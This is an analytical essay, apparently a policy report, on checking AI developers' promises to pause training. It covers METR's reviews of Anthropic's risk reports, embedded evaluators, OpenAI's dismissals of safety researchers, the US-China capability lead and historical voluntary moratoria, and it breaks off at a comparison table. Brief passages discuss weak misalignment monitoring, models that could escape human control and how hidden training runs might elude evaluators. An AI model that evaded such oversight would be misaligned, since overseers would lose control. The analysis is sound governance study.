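Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the remaining kinds of misalignment.

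Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

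That doubt removes much of the reassurance, because a clean result is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced one anyway. The argument from limited capabilities also weakens as models improve. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported, the length of task a model can manage would have more than doubled between mid-July and 20 November, when they published their figures.

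The October review was fairly light. METR had taken on the job before Anthropic offered closer access, and it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. For an earlier review, in 2025, METR received written answers and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and it interviewed key employees. For another earlier review, in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

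Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from its public Risk Report led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including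 METR's own tests.

In both reviews, METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. Anyone who relies on these reviews is therefore trusting METR's knowledge of the models more than Anthropic's argument.

### When Anthropic must commission a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Anthropic must disclose when it has removed material from a public report.

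Anthropic has sometimes done more than the rule requires. In 2025, before its policy included Risk Reports, it invited METR to review a pilot report.

An unfavourable review has no automatic consequence. A reviewer can embarrass Anthropic's managers, or persuade the board and the Trust to intervene, but can't stop a training run.

### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who receives a company's report can assess only the evidence the company chose to include. An evaluator embedded in the company might also notice a test that the company ran but never mentioned. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. They would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

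On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

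Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A second team can rerun a repeatable test, but it can't easily check impressions that the first team formed inside the company.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions. In METR's November assessment of research acceleration, for example, it let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

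METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions, but readers still have to take METR's word for most of the evidence behind its conclusions. The October reviewers had seen much less, but could publish everything they wrote.

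### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei pointed to banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The daily work may be similar, but a bank supervisor works for a public agency that has legal powers over the bank, and the bank did not choose that agency and can't dismiss it. By contrast, Anthropic chose METR, gave it access voluntarily and can withdraw that access.

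Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that under the rules for financial audits, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

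Gyges is right about authority. The objection about independence is harder to weigh, because few people can assess frontier models and many of them know each other. A strict independence rule would exclude much of the available expertise. METR has also published criticisms of Anthropic. But it made them while agreeing that the risk was low, so they don't show what would happen if an evaluator decided that a profitable model was too dangerous to continue.

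Staffing is a more practical problem. The six people who have to follow a frontier developer's work can investigate a few questions thoroughly, but they can't watch everything.

By Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit, while Accenture makes its money from corporate clients and so may have more reason to keep a large one happy. But even an evaluator that took no money from a developer would need the developer's permission to get access.

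Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. Depending on its wording, such a law could stop companies from choosing or dismissing their evaluators. Until such a law passes, the public would at least know if a company removed an evaluator, and rivals could treat the removal as a warning.

### Whether work has stopped or moved

No frontier developer is known to have stopped all training, so nobody has had to verify a complete halt. The table shows roughly what each source of evidence could show.

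| What must be true | Company documents | Commissioned review | Embedded evaluator | Employee who speaks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No covered training run continues | The company's word, perhaps months late | Records that the company supplies for a set period | Computing schedules and logs, if access extends to them | A particular run that the employee knows about |
| Internal use has ceased | Models in use at the report's cut-off date | Usage records for a set period | Current use of internal tools | Fairly strong evidence if many staff used the model |
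| Work has not moved elsewhere | Very little | Very little | Transfers that leave a trace inside the company | Departures of staff or deals with partners |

A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, so a company would struggle to hide one from an evaluator who could see its computing schedules. Deciding whether a run breaks the promise may be harder, so the evaluator needs a written rule that settles, for example, whether a pause in pretraining also covers reinforcement learning. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining until January is a convenient test of this kind of verification because METR's team is already inside the company and, with the right access, could report whether pretraining had started early.

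Internal use is harder to track from published documents. Anthropic's August report covered an internal-only system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The report came out on 14 August but described the models that existed on 15 July. Since Risk Reports can be up to six months apart, a breach that began just after a cut-off date might not appear in one for about seven months.

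Outsiders can sometimes examine how several companies use AI internally at the same time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. But the assessment covered only a month, and a company could change its practices as soon as such a study ended.

Outsiders also need to return and check whether a company has fixed the problems they found. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), METR found vulnerabilities in the older system it examined. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting its live system, but METR had not evaluated that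 claim.

Relocation of the work is the hardest possibility to rule out. An evaluator inside one company can't see whether a foreign partner, or a start-up founded by former employees, has taken it up. Checking would require similar access everywhere the work might plausibly go, or a way of tracking chips, which governments are better placed to provide.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an embedded evaluator depends on employees to explain what records mean and where to look. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed that this cooperation can be fragile. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

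The three researchers replied in a public letter on 8 October that working with outside safety organisations was part of their jobs. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that Korbak believed he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

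OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. It said it had investigated and found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publicly describe the conduct or the information involved.

According to EconoTimes's summary of a later *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

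The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company may reasonably protect its secrets, and disappearing messages destroy the record of what its staff have shared. But OpenAI's explanation is too vague for outsiders to judge whether the researchers did anything that justified dismissal.

Either way, other employees may become more cautious. If they don't know which contacts got their colleagues dismissed, their safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

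A developer could reduce the problem by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators and giving employees an approved channel that keeps a record. Direct access to systems would also help, because evaluators could look up training logs themselves instead of waiting for someone to volunteer them. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In those contracts, protection for employees who talk to the assessors may matter as much as access to models.

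### What a rival would need to know

Legislators and the public can use imperfect verification. METR's finding that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked is a reason to ask for better monitoring, even if nobody outside can inspect the examples. A rival deciding whether to match a halt has more at stake, because it could lose its position in the industry if the other company hadn't actually halted.

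A developer's rivals are also the people it most wants to hide the evidence from. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. The details that would convince a competitor that training had stopped might also reveal how to train a better model.

One way around this is for an evaluator to answer a narrow question, such as whether the company is running any training job above an agreed size, without describing the company's methods. METR's pilot with four companies suggests that competitors will sometimes admit the same evaluator. Each company would still have to trust the evaluator, and a Chinese developer might not accept an American nonprofit with friends at American companies. The evaluator would also have to answer quickly, since a rival that waits months for confirmation may have fallen too far behind for the answer to matter.

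The more a rival doubts that a developer will stop, the more accurate the evaluator must be to convince it. Suppose the rival sees a 40 per cent chance that the developer will really stop, and that the evaluator always confirms a genuine halt but also wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false ones. After a confirmation, the chance that the halt is real rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69 per cent.

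That would be enough in the earlier assurance game between two developers, where each needed better-than-even odds that the other would stop. With five rivals, each had to be about 87 per cent likely to stop. The evaluator could raise confidence in a rival from 40 to 87 per cent only if it confirmed no more than about one in ten false halts.

No one has published an estimate of that error rate for any embedded evaluator. A company could estimate it by hiding a few harmless training runs, with its board's knowledge, and counting how many the evaluators find.

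## Which developers the commitments leave out

An evaluator can confirm a halt only at a company that has promised to halt and has given the evaluator access. Several developers close to the frontier have done neither, and their progress limits how long the others can usefully stop.

### Who has promised what

Nine of the twelve frontier safety policies that METR counted in December 2025 came from American or British developers. The others came from Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None came from China. All the developers except Cohere had set some condition for halting, and six had conditions for halting both release and development.

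Simply counting developers gives Cohere as much weight as OpenAI, but the companies that make the most capable models matter more for halting AI development. The table compares METR's findings with each developer's best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores date from 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best score | Policy in METR's count | Conditions for halting |
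|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | Yes | Release and development, but since February 2026 dependent on rivals |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | Yes | Release and development |
| Moonshot (China) | 157.3 | No | None |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | Yes | Release and development |
| Alibaba (China) | 156.4 | No | None |
| xAI | 156.2 | Yes | Release only |
| DeepSeek (China) | 155.2 | No | None |
| Meta | 155.2 | Yes | Release and development |
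| Zhipu AI (China) | 152.0 | No | Seoul promise only |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | No | None |
| MiniMax (China) | 147.8 | No | Seoul promise only |
| Mistral AI (France) | 142.5 | No | Seoul promise only |

Eight developers scored above 155. Five of them had a policy, and four of those policies included a condition for halting development. The three without a policy were all Chinese. METR's count is a year old, so some of these companies may have published a policy since.

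The gap extends beyond Chinese developers. xAI was about as close to the frontier as Alibaba, and its halting condition covers only release. Its head, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing in a social media post in September, but the post did not add to the company's written obligations.

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments and so agreed, on paper, to stop in extreme cases. But METR found that none of the three had published a safety framework by December 2025, so outsiders had no thresholds to hold them to. Epoch AI's data include no 01.AI model newer than early 2024. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which now lead the Chinese field, never signed.

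Chinese companies have made other promises at home. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body, published in December 2024. They promised measures such as safety teams and adversarial testing, but named no capability at which they would stop. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI came closer to an if-then commitment with a risk framework that includes "red lines", but the framework does not bind the leading Chinese companies.

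Many of these developers also publish their models' weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

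In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If an American company stopped development because its model had gained a certain ability, an open-weight model with the same ability might therefore be free to download a few months later.

### Why the lead limits a stop

If every company with a policy stops at the same capability threshold, the danger still arrives when the first developer without one reaches that threshold. The stop delays the danger only by the lead those companies had over that developer, even if they don't mind being overtaken.

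In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that democracies can safely slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American companies slow down by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and endanger national security.

The limit applies to the total time the leading companies lose, whether they stop or slow down. If they have a 12-month lead and stop completely, their rivals catch up after 12 months. If they instead work at half speed, their rivals catch up after 24 months, but the leaders make only 12 months' worth of normal progress in that time, so they still lose 12 months.

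The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed Amodei's call within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promoted the objection that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Berkowitz saw no similar change of attitude in China.

Amodei's security argument holds only if losing the lead would be worse than the danger that prompted the slowdown. That is plausible if the danger is modest. But if a company thought its next model had a substantial chance of escaping human control, building it before a Chinese rival did would not protect anyone.

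### Turning a capability gap into months

On 1 September, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48 on Epoch AI's index, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.33. Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap of 5.15 points is equal to about 4.4 months of progress.

Comparing release dates gives the same result. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to match Kimi K3's score, came out on 5 March 2026. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months later, on 16 July.

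Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That is 16.7 points above Kimi K3, or about 14 months of progress at 14 points a year, but the comparison is unfair because Kimi K3 was almost four months old by then. If Chinese developers kept improving at that rate after July, their best model would have scored about 162 by November, and the American lead would be about ten and a half months.

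That assumption about Chinese progress is reasonable but uncertain. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. An American model first reached that score in April 2026, so Sentinel's forecast implied a roughly one in four chance that China would take more than about eleven months to follow.

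Other estimates vary widely:

- Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data that Epoch AI collected up to December 2025.
- In July, before Kimi K3, American officials and executives had relied on estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).
- After its release, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.
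- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

Expressing the gap as a percentage can make the lead look smaller than it is. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index was also about 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5's, and that difference corresponded to a lag of more than four months.

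The measured gap between models also depends on the tests used. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 when the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index in October. The company moved 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers, and made practical agent tasks count for more. Chinese models may therefore look closer to the leader on public tests than they are in practice.

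#### How much of the lead the announced delays use

Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up just under a third of a 4.4-month lead and about 13 per cent of a 10.5-month lead. Its 14-day wait before using a new model to build successors would use up at most a tenth of the shorter lead and 4 per cent of the longer one. That wait recurs with each new frontier model, so the lost time adds up, but both delays together are still well within the limit Amodei described.

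But this lead belongs to American companies as a group. In September's data, OpenAI's best model was 0.8 points behind Anthropic's, or about three weeks. Anthropic could not have stopped alone for four months and stayed ahead of OpenAI. To use the whole national lead, all the leading American developers would have to slow down together.

They would also struggle to tell when they had used it up. The 90 per cent confidence intervals on Epoch AI's index overlap slightly, running from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and from 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. Six weeks of normal progress amounts to only 1.6 points, too little for the index to detect reliably. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and companies may be using stronger ones internally.

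A single figure also hides large differences between abilities. Users rated Kimi K3 above every other tested model at building web interfaces, but it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems on the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Some American models solved close to 90 per cent. A company that stops because of a model's hacking skill needs to know its lead in hacking, which may be much shorter or longer than its lead on the index.

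### Whether followers could keep going alone

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at their present speed after American companies stopped. They might slow down, because some of their progress depends on American companies.

Developers that trail the leading companies depend partly on those companies' models. They can train their own models on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, although analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their rivals would eventually have nothing better to copy. If they also stopped publishing research, rivals would eventually have no new American findings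 to use, and would less often be able to see that a difficult approach works before spending money on it.

Followers would keep these benefits at the start of a stop, because customers could still use the existing American models and followers could keep learning from them. They would lose this help once they had nearly caught up. No Chinese model has yet set the record on Epoch AI's index, so nobody has seen how fast a Chinese developer would advance with no stronger model ahead of it. If followers slowed to half their usual speed throughout the stop, a lead of ten and a half months would last 21 months. If they slowed only after drawing level, the lead would still last ten and a half months, but they would then pull ahead more slowly than Amodei feared.

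Followers also depend on chips. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Anthropic claims, The Decoder reported, that Chinese developers stay close partly by using smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in stressing this. Kyle Chan put more weight on efficiency in testimony to a congressional committee on China. He argued that Chinese companies have had to find engineering solutions because they have less computing power and capital.

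A company's decision to stop would not cut off its rivals' access to chips, which only governments can restrict. It could even make chips easier to get, because the owners of data centres the company no longer needed would look for other tenants.

New companies could shorten a halt in development. Thinking Machines, which a former chief technology officer of OpenAI launched in early 2025, released models in July 2026 that scored about as well as the best model from eleven months earlier. METR did not list it among the companies with policies or the Seoul signatories. Pledges also don't bind people who leave a company, so researchers who objected to a long halt could take what they know to a rival or start their own firm.

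The Chinese field changes especially fast. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes it as a changing group of dozens of developers, compared with three leading American companies, and notes that few people had heard of DeepSeek before its breakthrough in early 2025. Even if every leading developer signed a pledge this year, the pledge could be missing an important one by next year.

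### How much a few companies could achieve

The argument for partial coverage is that very few companies have ever advanced the frontier of AI. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on Epoch AI's index. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. All three have if-then policies, so an agreement among them would cover every developer that set a record in that period.

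If those three had stopped on 1 September, the strongest developer outside the agreement would have needed about four months to reach the record. On the November estimate, it would need about ten. The five-month pause in the earlier hypothetical example of Larkfield would have been slightly too long in September but well within the time available in November. Three companies may well be enough for safeguards that engineers already know how to build.

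The American lead is probably too short for the research that Amodei hopes to do with the extra time. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment, but most of these estimates put the American lead at less than that. His plan therefore begins with evaluators inside each company, then adds common limits, some of them needing government support, for companies in democratic countries, and then seeks agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

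## How voluntary restraint has fared in other fields

Scientists and companies in other fields have sometimes restrained themselves without a law requiring it. In 1974, biologists around the world promised to put off certain genetic experiments, and they did. American chemical companies adopted a common set of safety codes in 1989, but the codes did little to cut pollution. The owners of American nuclear plants have inspected one another since the early 1980s, and the plants became much safer, though a powerful regulator also oversaw them. None of these efforts required a company to stop developing its main product while competitors carried on, so each is only a partial guide to an AI halt.

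### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague warned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, that genes from a tumour virus his laboratory was studying might spread among people if they got into *E. coli*. Berg held off on putting the genes into the bacteria.

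In 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for caution. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss both.

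That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The participants decided that most of the research could go ahead under strict conditions, which ended the moratorium after about seven months. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed" even though many scientists objected to it. Both had helped to organise the conference, and the 1974 letter made no provision for inspections, so their claim means only that no breach came to light.

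Scientists had unusually good reasons to comply. The halt was narrow, and they knew when they would next discuss it. Because scientists compete mainly to publish first, a biologist lost little by waiting as long as everyone else waited, and a forbidden experiment would probably have been hard to publish. So their position was closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without revealing its training methods.

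The threat of legislation helped too. *Trust in Science*, a paper on later calls to ban the editing of inherited human genes, quotes Berg's recollection that the scientists feared "crippling restrictions" if the matter became a public debate. Time's *Doomsday* reports that four lawyers lectured them at Asilomar on their legal responsibilities. No statute required the moratorium, but the scientists who observed it were thinking about what legislators and courts might do.

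#### How funding rules took over

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines to replace the scientists' own arrangements. The guidelines set a level of containment for each type of experiment. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

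Legislators proposed several laws on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, but none passed. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the NIH could still exert control over the research by withholding money, because it funded the vast majority of it. Within two years, rules backed by the threat of losing NIH funding had replaced the voluntary halt. Governments lack this leverage over frontier AI developers, which raise their money from investors and customers.

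Private money was already a problem for the biologists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of gene cloning in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter calling for the halt. The moratorium covered only experiments, so the application did not break it, but it shows that people can prepare to profit from a technology while honouring a promise to pause it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Critics pointed out that the NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded work. Stanford replied that it would require companies licensing its patent to follow them.

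In early 1977, during a race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher mistakenly thought it was ready for use. But his colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February and kept working with the cloned genes for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. The laboratory was required to follow the NIH's guidelines, which had come out less than a year earlier.

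The moratorium also ended easily because the danger turned out to be small. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had since performed millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health, so governments could relax the rules. AI developers who paused might instead confirm that the danger was real and that nobody knew how to remove it. The biologists never had to keep their agreement after a finding like that.

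### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

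Responsible Care consisted of six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets. One code required the "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but let each company decide how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

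#### Whether members polluted less

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The plants already had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and tracked whether each firm did better or worse than expected from one year to the next.

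Firms in Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms outside it, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant only with its own record over time. That method controls better for hidden differences between firms, but its estimate of membership's effect relies only on the few that joined or left during the study. The safest conclusion is that membership did not make firms clean up faster.

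The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. A member could therefore truthfully report great progress under Responsible Care, although firms that had made no pledge were doing at least as well. The same could happen with frontier safety policies. If safeguards improve across the industry, measuring how much the pledges contributed requires comparing developers that made them with developers that didn't.

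King and Lenox argue that a voluntary code without penalties attracts firms that want to benefit from its reputation, and then shields them from scrutiny. Outsiders see that a company has joined and stop checking what it does. Membership protected polluters because few people could judge a plant's performance for themselves, and few can judge an AI developer's safeguards either.

The programme has a better record on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimates that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 per cent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A second method also found a reduction, but one less than a quarter as large, so the size of the effect is doubtful. A likely reason for the better record is that an explosion wrecks the company's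 own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. By the same logic, an AI developer's pledge should work best against failures that would embarrass the developer.

#### What outside certification changed

An industry representative responded to the criticism in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by saying that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. Companies had previously assessed their own compliance, but from 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor.

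Third-party certification of voluntary programs made little measurable difference in two studies. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared program members' plants with others between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

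These results don't show that auditing is useless. Members may have improved before certification became compulsory, and an average can hide plants that did change. But a company can prove to an auditor that it has a management system without polluting any less. Evaluators at AI companies could face the same problem if they check whether a developer followed its own procedures, and those procedures demand little. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes need both impartial checks and an outside power to discipline members, such as campaigning groups or the threat of regulation.

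### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own safety. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to explain how INPO transformed the industry. The companies were hostages of each other in the sense that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them.

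INPO's inspections are far more demanding than a Responsible Care self-assessment. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, described how the inspections worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people visited each of 66 sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some just for that visit. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review.

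INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5 (problems serious enough for a shutdown). Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies privately and revealed every grade. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.

The industry's mutual insurer could also look at the grades, and it charged less to cover well-rated plants. No company ever left INPO. A company that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and might have lost its cover.

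#### The regulator in the background

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, couldn't close a plant by itself, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. When the owner failed to fix the problems, INPO sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

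King and Lenox drew on a later article by Rees to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. A regulatory agency, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish a company that ignored its peers.

The plants improved. Wallace (2011) reported in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none by 2011, while radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Wallace was a former nuclear company executive and hardly neutral, but such figures are easy to check. It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every company joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also regulated all of them.

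Critics have worried that the NRC was too passive. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, accused it of giving in to the industry and leaving it to regulate itself. The worry has returned. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that the NRC planned to inspect plants less often, partly because its chairman considered the industry's own safety culture strong. At the same time, several reactor start-ups were hesitating to join INPO. Only one of the nine companies in a government programme to test new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers, though most had not refused to join and some were years from producing electricity. But INPO's success depended on every company taking part, and it has no power to make newcomers join.

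### How frontier AI compares

The table sets the three cases beside frontier AI on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Condition | DNA moratorium | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
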